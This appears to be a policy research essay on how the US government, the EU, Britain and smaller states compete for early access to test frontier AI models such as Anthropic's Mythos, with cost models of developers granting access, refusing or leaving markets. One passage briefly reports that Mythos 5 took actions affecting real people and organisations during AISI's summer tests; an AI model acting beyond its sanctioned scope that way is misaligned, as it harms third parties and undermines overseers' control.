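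A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also noted that the developers were American and said the White House had taken the same approach to "every new frontier model". The security reason is plausible, because Mythos had reportedly found weaknesses in classified US government systems, and officials may not want even an ally to learn of such weaknesses before fixing them. But this would only justify letting American testers go first, not keeping AISI out for good.

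It is harder to tell whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request. The company released the model 23 days before Politico's story, and the reports do not give the date of the cyber director's office's request. Butcher wrote that the White House gave the instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Those two claims are hard to reconcile because the model came out on September 1, so AISI would have needed it in August to test it before release.

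Some evidence suggests an earlier request. The official described a policy covering every new frontier model, and Anthropic was already coordinating foreign access with the government on 1 September. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. An American-first policy could explain both cases if US testers had finished testing Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic therefore withheld a model from AISI before anyone reported a request to do so, but officials may already have made one. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for caution, because Mythos 5 had taken actions affecting real people and organisations during AISI's summer tests. The company declined to comment to Politico. After what happened in June, the most likely explanation is that it was already doing what it thought American officials wanted, whether or not they had explicitly asked.

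On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but the reported reversal came 40 days after Mythos 5.1 was released. The reversal allowed developers to share their models with AISI but did not require them to.

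### An order, a request and a delay

The June order worked immediately, but it was clumsy. It took a popular product away from Americans, drew a lawsuit and questions from Congress, and took two more letters to undo. The September request avoided these problems. Officials did not have to find a statute that applied, paying customers lost nothing, and the public learned of the request only because someone talked to reporters.

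A request is also much harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion could ask a court to cancel the order because it had taken away something Legion was paying for. The company that did not share Mythos 5.1 with AISI had no legal duty to do so, so it is difficult to see what Britain could have challenged.

The order probably made the request harder to refuse. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the government's "voluntary" review, and a developer that ignored a request about foreign testers would face the same threat. The evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic, which had been through the events of June and appeared to have complied with the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so its response to the request is less clear.

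In both episodes the US government delayed foreign access rather than ending it. Fable's foreign users lost access for less than three weeks, and the September request was only for American testers to go first. But a delay can stop a government from testing a model before release. Suppose Heron is ready for testers on 2 May and launches on 1 June. If American officials take 20 of those 30 days, AISI has ten left, enough for its automated tests but not for the deeper ones that take several weeks. If they take all 30, AISI has no time to test before the launch.

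A developer could solve this by letting both governments test at once, as the American and British institutes did with a version of Claude in 2024. But the June executive order provides for the US government to see a model before "other trusted partners" do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview". If AISI counts as one of those partners, it could lose its testing time on every covered model without anyone making another request.

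### What restrains the veto

Allies can object, but there is little sign that European objections to the June order made a difference. Two days after the order, the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at that month's G7 summit in Evian, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. The controls ended once Anthropic had dealt with American concerns about its safeguards.

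Britain seems to have done better in October. It was asking only for one trusted institute to be able to test models, rather than for hundreds of millions of Europeans to be able to use them. The United States also benefits from AISI's work, which gave American officials a reason to relent. Still, the credit given to Narayan rests on one newspaper's account of private talks.

The larger diplomatic damage may take years to appear. RUSI argues that sudden cut-offs encourage allies to build their own models. It notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model. It also expects countries in the Global South to rely more on Chinese models, which Singapore's national AI programme already uses. Officials who think they are stopping an immediate danger from a model may not give this later damage much weight.

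Developers have a more immediate reason to resist, because they want to sell abroad. Anthropic complained in June that recalling models over flaws as small as Fable's would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. The June order also affected American customers, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. But HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it can check nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans.

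This commercial restraint protects foreign customers much better than foreign testers, because Anthropic would lose a lot of money if it could not sell Fable in Europe but lost no obvious sales by keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

Open-weight models are the clearest limit on the veto. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, AISI and ENISA can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further without asking anyone. The US government has no say over a Chinese developer's release. AISI estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how long the United States could keep a given ability from foreign testers. However, open weights don't help a government that wants to examine the next closed American model before its launch.

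### If EU law demands what US law forbids

EU and American law did not conflict in June, partly because the AI Office could not enforce its powers until August. A complete US ban on foreign use also avoids much of the conflict. A new model that never reaches European customers probably never enters the EU market, so the AI Office has at best an arguable right to test it.

American restrictions and European demands are more likely to conflict if American officials let a developer sell a model in Europe but forbid deeper access to it. This was nearly the case in September, when Fable 5.1 was on general sale and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. If the two share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, the AI Office could have demanded Fable 5.1 without its safeguards, which would have been very similar to Mythos 5.1. The AI Office's first formal requests, sent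 in August, were only for information.

Suppose Heron goes on sale in the EU on 1 June, and in July the AI Office uses Article 92 to demand its weights. The Commerce Department then tells the developer that it needs a licence to give those weights to any foreign national. A Californian company would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department. If it didn't, it would risk criminal penalties from a government that has jurisdiction over its offices and executives, and it may have only 90 minutes to decide. If it refuses the AI Office, it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. It would pay that fine only after a lengthy procedure, and it could appeal.

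RUSI prefers the European approach in one respect, because the AI Office's powers rest on a published law, while the US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it wants to see first. But in this dispute, the developer would obey the government that could hurt it more and sooner, regardless of which had the clearer law.

The developer could try to satisfy both by applying for a licence, which would turn the dispute into a negotiation between the US government and the Commission. Alternatively, Article 92 allows independent evaluators, so the Commission could appoint American experts to study the weights in the United States and send their conclusions to Brussels. Inviting European officials to examine Heron in San Francisco would not work, because releasing the weights to a foreigner there would still be a deemed export.

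It would probably be safe to send the finding that Heron completed 55 of 100 hacking tasks, but it might not be safe to send the attack code Heron wrote. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual outputs could count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop other controlled items. The Commission would also rely on experts whose own government could order them to stop.

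The Commission could respond to a refusal by restricting Heron's sales in Europe. That would punish the developer for obeying its own government, and the AI Office still would not have the weights.

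## Whether a developer would give up a market rather than grant access

A threat to restrict Heron's sales in Europe works only if the developer values those sales more than what it would lose by giving officials access. Any government whose leverage comes from its market has this problem. If the developer would rather leave the market, officials get no access and their citizens lose the product.

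### The developer's three options

Suppose a government demands to test Heron. The developer can grant access, which costs it c. It can refuse and keep selling, at an expected penalty of pF, where F is the size of the penalty and p, as before, is the chance of paying it. Or the developer can leave the market and lose m, the profit it would have made there. If it cares only about money, it grants access when

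c < pF and c < m

Both conditions have to hold. If a state has huge fines but few customers, m may be too low, and the developer would leave to avoid the fine. Even in a state with many customers, pF may be too low if the regulator is timid, and the developer would then stay and ignore the demand.

This extends the earlier comparison of costs to include the option of leaving the market. In the earlier terms, c is G minus B, so it can be zero or negative for a tester as useful as AISI.

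Staff time is probably the cheapest part of c. If each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, a dozen working on access for a month would cost $1 million. Delay can cost far more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the analyst firm Sacra. If a new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, holding it back for a week would cost about $64 million in sales. The cost of leaks is harder to estimate, because they are unlikely but the theft of a model's weights could cost billions.

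c also includes displeasure in the host state. Since the White House's September request about AISI, a developer has had to consider how American officials would react to each foreign government it gives access to. The Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic was unrelated to foreign testers, and a federal judge blocked it in August, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

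m is only the profit that a developer would lose by leaving the market. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), but leaving Europe would still make it worse off, because training its models would cost as much as before. Gross margin is therefore a better guide to m than operating profit. *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (The Irish Times, 2026) puts it above 80 per cent before subtracting training costs and the share that goes to resellers such as Amazon.

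Even that may overstate m while computing power is scarce, because a company that can't serve all its customers could sell to Americans what it stopped selling to Europeans. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position, since Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. But it could soon have spare capacity instead. Almazora reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing and must pay about 80 per cent of that however much it uses. With spare capacity, leaving Europe would save it very little, and m would be close to its whole European revenue.

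### What a 3 per cent fine is worth

The AI Act's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so a company growing as fast as Anthropic faces a smaller fine relative to its current revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The Commission could therefore fine it at most about $138 million in 2026, an amount Anthropic took in every 18 hours at its third-quarter rate.

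If revenue has grown g-fold since the year on which the fine is based, the maximum is 3/g per cent of current revenue. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue would be about $50.2 billion, 11 times the 2025 figure, and the maximum fine would be 0.27 per cent of current revenue. A year earlier, the fine would have been based on 2024 revenue. Three per cent of that is less than $12 million, so the Act's alternative maximum of €15 million would have applied if the Commission had already had the power to issue fines.

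On the same assumption, the maximum rises to about $1.5 billion in January 2027, when 2026 becomes the preceding year. If the Commission counts back from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, its slow procedure would allow a larger fine. A refusal in October 2026 could lead to a decision in spring 2027, when the higher maximum would apply. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. If it earned that much in 2027, a $1.5 billion fine would be 1.9 per cent of the year's revenue.

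Slower-growing companies get much less of a discount. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, Alphabet's maximum fine would be about $12 billion, almost 90 times Anthropic's for the same refusal.

### A large, a middling and a small market

Little is public about where Anthropic's customers are. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site, reports, based on the company's draft filing, that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. That is roughly $1.5 billion across Europe, Britain, Japan and all other foreign markets. The EU's share is unknown.

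The example below therefore uses a real total and assumed shares. The total is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four, or about $68 billion a year. The example assumes that half the revenue in each market is profit the company would lose by leaving. It also assumes that all three governments have copied the EU's fine, that each wants to test one model a year, and that granting access costs $15 million, as in the Heron example.

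| | Large market | Middling market | Small market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue (assumed) | 15% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Revenue there per year | $10.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $20 million |
| m, the profit lost by leaving | $5.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $10 million |
| p, the chance of the maximum fine (assumed) | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| pF, with F at $138 million | $28 million | $7 million | $28 million |
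| c, the cost of granting access (assumed) | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Cheapest option | Grant access | Refuse and stay | Leave |

The large market is meant to resemble the EU, using Siegmann and Anderljung's minimum estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market. The company grants access there because doing so costs $15 million, which is less than either alternative.

The middling market has about Britain's share of the world economy. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, judge that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, but in this example the company would not leave, since it would lose $1 billion a year to save $15 million. The weak point is p, because if ministers have said publicly that they fear losing the model, as Jonathan Reynolds did in December, the company can reasonably expect them not to punish it.

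The small market has roughly Iceland's share of the world economy. Its government is as determined as the EU's and its law sets the same fine, but the company can escape a fine of any size by leaving the market and giving up $10 million in profit.

The power to stop sales could matter more than the fine. Suppose the company also sees a 2 per cent chance that the government will bar it from selling for a year. In the large market, that adds $102 million to the expected penalty, almost four times what the fine adds. In the middling market, it adds about $20 million, enough that the company would grant access instead of refusing. In the small market, it adds only $200,000.

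The risk of angering the host state can reverse these results. If the company sees a 1 per cent chance that letting in foreign testers would lead to a $10 billion loss at home, c rises by $100 million to $115 million. It would then refuse access even to the large market's government if it feared only the 2026 fine. With the 2027 maximum of $1.5 billion and the same 20 per cent chance, the expected fine would be $300 million, so the company would grant access.

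The company's decision also depends on what the government asks for. Sending documents might cost the company $200,000, and Stan notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. On these numbers, even the small market could probably get documents but not the model.

### What Italy got by blocking ChatGPT

Governments have shut out AI products, and companies have withdrawn some of their own, but none of the cases below involved a demand to test a model before release. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after meeting most of the authority's conditions. The company published clearer privacy information, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age.

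The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI objected that this was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. On those figures alone, OpenAI should have left Italy, but it stayed, partly because web forms and an age prompt are cheap, so c was low. It also risked losing much more than the Italian market, because data protection authorities elsewhere in Europe were looking into ChatGPT and could have followed Italy's example.

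In January 2025 the same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block within days but did not get the answers it wanted. DeepSeek had little Italian revenue to protect, and Italians could still download its open weights.

In the most recent case, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI restricted Grok's image tools, and both governments restored access within about a month. The governments got a safer product and promises about future conduct. As in Italy, the company gave way on something that was easy to change and was already embarrassing it elsewhere.

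### Leaving part of a market

In June 2023, Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers for carrying their work. The government estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year and Google about C$172 million. Meta chose to withdraw instead. It removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and was still blocking it more than two years later, so it paid nothing under the law. Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

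Meta kept its Canadian users and nearly all of its advertising. It gave up only news links, which it said made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. So the relevant m is the profit on the smallest thing a company can withdraw to escape the law, which may be far less than its profit in the whole country. An AI developer could similarly keep selling last year's model in Europe and withhold only the new one. Customers would stay for a while, and officials would still have no right, or only an arguable one, to test the new model.

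Withdrawing can also be a way to bargain. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 over a similar law, and lifted the block about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Sam Altman went less far in May 2023, when he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. None of the leading American developers is known to have left the EU over the Act since then.

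### Launching late in Europe

Developers have delayed launches much more often than they have left markets. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received the documents it needed. Bard launched there a month later with more information and controls for users. The regulator got documents and changes before the EU launch, but the public in the United States and Britain had been using Bard since March.

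OpenAI's video generator, Sora, reached the EU and Britain in February 2025, almost three months after its American launch. In April 2025 Meta's licence for Llama 4 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the model directly, though they could use products that others built with it. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it left out the EU and Britain. The companies did not publicly tie each decision to a particular demand, and European regulators are not known to have obtained any access to the models in return.

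Delaying a launch costs a developer little because customers keep using the old model. At the assumed $5.1 billion a year, Anthropic's profit in Europe would be about $14 million a day. If 5% of that profit depended on having the newest model, launching it 30 days late would cost about $21 million. That is only a little more than the assumed cost of granting access, so a slightly more intrusive demand would make delay the cheaper choice.

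The biggest gaps in European access during 2026 involved Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic was responding to the danger of the models and to its own government, and no one has shown that European law was a reason. The company has given up sales for similar reasons before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that it had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer willing to do that may not treat m as a simple limit on what it will give up.

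### What exclusion costs the state

A state that bars a leading model also hurts itself. Its companies lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep, and the people who defend its networks lose it too. If Germany barred Heron, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a bank in Frankfurt, but the bank could not use it to find its own weaknesses first. Developers know this, so they may doubt that a government would carry out the threat, which would lower p.

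The usual reply is that other models can fill the gap. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that changing model providers is little more than a configuration change, because a business doesn't lose a network of friends or sellers when it moves. They put the price of a million tokens (pieces of words) of output at $1.15 for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also think most organisations would gain little by replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one. A tax authority that uses AI to find fraud, for example, still has to justify each decision in law and handle appeals.

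Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models appear. Almazora adds that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending. If switching is this easy, it strengthens a state's threat to exclude a developer from its market in two ways. Exclusion would harm the state's citizens less, which makes the threat more believable, and it would harm the developer more, because customers who move to a rival may not come back.

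This reply is weaker for cyber security. A six-month-old model may be good enough for tax returns, but defenders need to find a flaw before an attacker with the newest model does. In a comment on the essay, a proposer of a European "CERN for AI", a large public laboratory, also objected that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind, citing a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag on cyber tasks is more favourable to open models, but even four months is a long time for a bank to be exposed.

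The Commission's response also depends on how many developers refuse. If Anthropic alone refused a European demand, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, which would both have good reason to cooperate while they took the business. The Commission could then bar Anthropic's newest model, and Europe could tolerate the loss. If the US government told all three to refuse, the Commission would have to drop its demand or cut Europe off from nearly all the leading closed models, and it would probably drop the demand.

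## Why states with neither developers nor a large market get little access

Most governments have neither legal authority over a frontier developer's head office nor a large market they can threaten to close to it. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Singapore and India are the most useful to compare, because each has set up an AI safety institute and several have signed agreements with developers. Some of their public bodies now use models that ordinary customers cannot get. There is much less evidence that any of these governments has tested a leading American model before its release, and the strongest evidence is one phrase about Japan in a company announcement.

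### What six governments have received

On 11 May 2026, officials from South Korea's foreign ministry, intelligence service, AI Safety Institute, internet security agency (KISA) and other bodies met Anthropic's head of global policy. According to Digital Today, they asked the company to share information about security weaknesses in major systems before disclosing them publicly. Granting this request would not have given the institute a model to test.

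In early June, KISA, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom got access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The US export order blocked all three within about two weeks, according to Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which some other early users kept, so it is unclear which version the three Korean organizations lost. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, South Korea's science ministry still had no date for restoring KISA's access, according to 안 (2026), in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나 [종합]*.

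South Korea signed an agreement with Anthropic while the order was still in force. According to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*, the Korean AI Safety Institute and the company are to evaluate models and agents together and quickly share information about cyber threats. The science ministry also wants to assess the risk of misuse in Korean. The terms, as 박 describes them, do not specify whether any of this testing would happen before a model's release.

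Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 April. The text, published by the Australian Government (2026), provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the country's AI Safety Institute. It is not legally binding and does not mention testing before release. In its announcement, Anthropic went further, promising to take part in joint safety evaluations and to share its findings on new capabilities.

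By September the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also defends Australian networks, had access to "the most advanced frontier models available". Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry that this access relied entirely on a digital connection with the United States, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). She also suggested that the government could force developers to let it test their newest models early, so her agency probably could not already count on doing so.

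Like ENISA, the Korean and Australian agencies with access defend computer networks. A developer may find it easier to give a model to such an agency than to a safety institute, because the agency fixes flaws that criminals might otherwise use the model to exploit, and nobody expects it to judge whether the model was fit for release. Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

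Japan could be an exception. When Anthropic announced its Australian agreement, it compared it to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. Read literally, this means Japan's institute gets early access, but because the sentence describes three institutes together, Japan may only get the information. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of its agreement with the Japanese institute mentioned evaluation methods and monitoring trends. Neither announcement names a model that Japan tested before release.

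The Japanese government wants more access than it has. In June 2026 it published a draft plan for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, with Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that in November the government was planning to ask American companies for early data on software vulnerabilities. The planned request resembles the one South Korea made in May, and it does not settle the question about Japan's institute.

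It is unclear whether the government of Canada, India or Singapore has tested an unreleased American model. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list that includes Canada and India, but the organisations there could be banks or power companies rather than public bodies. Singapore is not on the list, but the list is incomplete, since it names only 14 countries. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that his country was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, according to *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (Karadeglija, 2026). That could describe a country with or without early access.

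### Joint tests of public models

A state without early access might hope to get it through a friendly government that has it. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their safety institutes in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia.

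The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that had been public since July. American, British and Singaporean experts led the work, which covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In a second exercise, published in early 2025, members tested two models that were already public, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

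In a third exercise, in July 2025, members tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyber attacks. They used both open and closed models and took their tasks from public benchmarks. They said they cared more about learning how to run such tests than about how any particular model performed.

Public models suit these exercises because every institute can run the same one without negotiating with its developer, and members can publish everything they find. But the exercises gave no member early access. The American and British institutes did test unreleased models together in 2024, which they could do because both had arrangements with the developers. They are not known to have passed a model to another member, and a tester that has promised confidentiality could not do so without the developer's permission.

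Members may still share private findings, but the Australian evidence suggests that few of these reach other members. Bradshaw said her agency was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about abnormal behaviour by AI agents, even though Australia belongs to the network, has an agreement with Anthropic and shares intelligence with the United States and Britain. In March 2026, Australia and Canada agreed that their institutes should cooperate (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). The institutes can share methods and staff, but neither can give the other access to a model that it cannot access itself.

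### A refusal costs little

The simplest explanation for this record is that developers risk little by refusing these governments. Japan's main AI law, passed in 2025, contains no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is about what a developer spends on one engineer in a week, at the $1 million a year assumed earlier.

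These governments cannot compel access because they have no such law, but Britain gets access without such a law. Market size doesn't explain much of the difference, because the Japanese and Indian economies are roughly as large as Britain's. India also has far more people than the EU, though a country with many users may still bring a developer little revenue. If developers granted access strictly according to how much they would lose by refusing, Japan should have about as much access as Britain.

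A developer loses little by refusing early access to a state with neither developers nor a large market, but this matters mainly when the developer has no other reason to grant it. A developer that already works with two good testers may not want another, however good it is.

### Why a third tester is worth less

Suppose Heron has 24 serious flaws before launch, and fixing each one in time is worth $1 million to its developer. Any competent institute finds each flaw with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The first institute to test Heron finds 12 flaws on average. The second finds 12 as well, but the first has already reported half of them, so it adds only 6. The third adds 3. In general, the nth tester adds

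24 × (1/2)ⁿ

new flaws. If admitting each institute costs the developer $5 million in staff time and risk, it will admit two and refuse the third. All three are equally skilled, so the third is unlucky only in its place in the queue.

The American institute will usually get access first because the United States hosts the developers. Britain's AISI came second partly because it started in 2023, when almost no one else was asking for access. On this account, a Korean or Canadian institute could be as skilled as AISI, but the developer might no longer need it.

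An institute can improve its chances by testing for flaws that other institutes don't test for. Suppose Heron has six more flaws that appear only when people write to it in Korean, and the first two institutes test it only in English. A Korean institute that came third would, on average, find three of these flaws and three of the six that the English tests had missed. Its work would then be worth $6 million, and the developer would give it access. The network's finding of weaker safeguards outside English suggests that this example is realistic. South Korea's agreement with Anthropic, which emphasizes Korean, may be an attempt to fill such a gap in testing.

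The example probably overstates how much later testers add, since real institutes share methods and tend to find the same things. But a Japanese bank might trust a Japanese institute's report more than an American one, which would be useful to a developer selling to Japanese banks.

Each additional tester also adds to the risk of a leak and to the engineering work. If each institute has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important about Heron, the combined risk is about 3 per cent with three institutes and about 18 per cent with twenty. In an earlier example, helping one government took a dozen engineers a month, so helping twenty at once would take 240, in the weeks when the company can least spare them.

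Anthropic gave Mythos to about 200 organisations despite the risk of leaks, but they work on the company's terms, which might not suit the Australian government. In October 2026 the company merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, and at each higher level it blocks fewer cyber tasks but checks identity and security more strictly, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Participants must also agree to let their data be retained. AISI, however, negotiated an arrangement in which developers keep no logs of its tests. An institute that wants to ask about secret weapons research needs something similar, so a developer cannot simply give it the same terms as other partners.

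Small states also get some of the benefit of testing without doing any themselves. When AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it in the model, users in Seoul are safer too. Anyone can read AISI's published results on Mythos, and the institute gives away Inspect, its testing software. A finance minister with a tight budget could reasonably ask why the country should pay to repeat the work. Some governments may lack early access partly because they have never pressed hard for it.

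Relying on other governments' tests has limits, though. AISI keeps many results private and often publishes the rest after a model's launch, too late for officials in other countries to influence it. The American and British governments also have no duty to test for dangers that matter mainly to Koreans or Indians.

### Small institutes and new ones

Another explanation is that many of these institutes are not yet good enough to interest a developer. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, committed A$29.9 million to it, and planned to open it in early 2026. AISI's annual budget is roughly four times that entire commitment. Australian officials say they have persuaded Australians working in Silicon Valley to come home and join the institute, but a new team needs time to learn the work, so developers probably do not yet treat it as AISI's equal.

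This explanation is weaker for Japan and Singapore, which both set up their institutes in 2024, within months of AISI, and have both led international tests. The American institute gets access with a budget of about $10 million a year, so developers don't refuse to deal with a team just because it is small. But that institute has other parts of a powerful government behind it, so its example gives Australia little reason to expect the same access.

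Skill also comes partly from access. AISI was inexperienced when Google DeepMind first gave it a model, and it improved by testing more than 30 models. An institute can practise on open-weight models, including strong Chinese ones that trail the frontier by a few months, but this won't teach it how a particular American company's newest safeguards work or give it a record of keeping that company's secrets. Institutes that start early can therefore extend their lead, even if later ones hire equally able people.

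### The host state and its allies

American officials may also influence which foreigners get access. Anthropic expanded Glasswing after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The Financial Times described the countries on its list as friendly to the United States. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, from the news digest Latent Space, reported plans to give Mythos to members of NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A developer that fears its own government would naturally start with countries that officials are unlikely to object to.

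However, the host state's objections cannot be the original reason for the exclusion, because in 2024 the American government was helping to build the international network and there was no reported request to keep models from foreign testers. Even so, most institutes tested public models. The export order and the September request came two years later and made the existing gap harder to close. They also affected Britain, which had more to lose. Its AI minister has since confirmed that it will retain early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, but a similar assurance would not help a government that had no early access.

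Close intelligence ties may be the real reason Britain got early access. They would make an American developer less worried about leaks and American officials less likely to object. Membership of the Five Eyes is not enough, since Canada and Australia did not get Mythos for safety testing in April. It could still be necessary, because both governments with well-documented early access to American models are members.

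Alliances are a weaker explanation for who gets restricted releases. India and Switzerland have no defence treaty with the United States, but organisations in both countries were on the Glasswing list. South Korea has one, but the June order still cut it off. A friendly relationship probably helps a country's companies and network defenders get a restricted model, but it is a much weaker predictor of whether a safety institute gets one before any customer does.

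### One clear success with many possible causes

Britain is the only government confirmed to get regular early access to the leading American developers' models without having a large market or power over those developers. It also had almost every other advantage. It started early, spent heavily, hired well, shared intelligence with the United States and had Google DeepMind in London, and its prime minister asked the heads of three companies for access in person. Because Britain is the only confirmed case, nobody can say which of these advantages mattered most or whether one of them would have been enough alone.

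The cases of Australia and Canada suggest that intelligence ties are not enough to secure access. Japan's and India's economies make it hard to attribute Britain's success to the size of its market. Since the gap already existed in 2024, American restrictions can explain only part of what happened in 2026. The most plausible explanation is that developers lose little by refusing these states and gain less from each additional tester, so they would leave out even a competent institute that arrived late. But the figures for Heron are invented, and no developer has published its reasons for turning a government away.

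Singapore would be an especially good test because it is small, belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO, and has an institute with several years of experience. If developers have refused to give it early access, skill is not enough. If it has quietly received early access, a state can do so without a large market, a leading developer or membership of those alliances. Japan could provide similar evidence if Anthropic or the Japanese government named one model that Japan's institute had tested before release, and said how long the institute had access and which safeguards were switched off.

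## How states with neither propose to gain leverage

Middle powers are roughly the advanced economies without leading AI developers of their own. Most proposals for them aim to ensure that they can use the best models, because Anthropic's limits on Mythos and the June export order showed how suddenly they could lose that ability. Testing models before release is a separate goal, and a plan that achieves one may not help with the other.

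### The September call and the Paris declaration

Norway and Finland led the most prominent attempt at joint pressure. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The number of countries rose to 21 a day later (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) and to 26, including France, by 25 September (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026).

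The United States, China and Britain did not sign. Britain already gets early access, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency. Japan and India had also not signed on 22 September, and South Korea was not among the first signatories.

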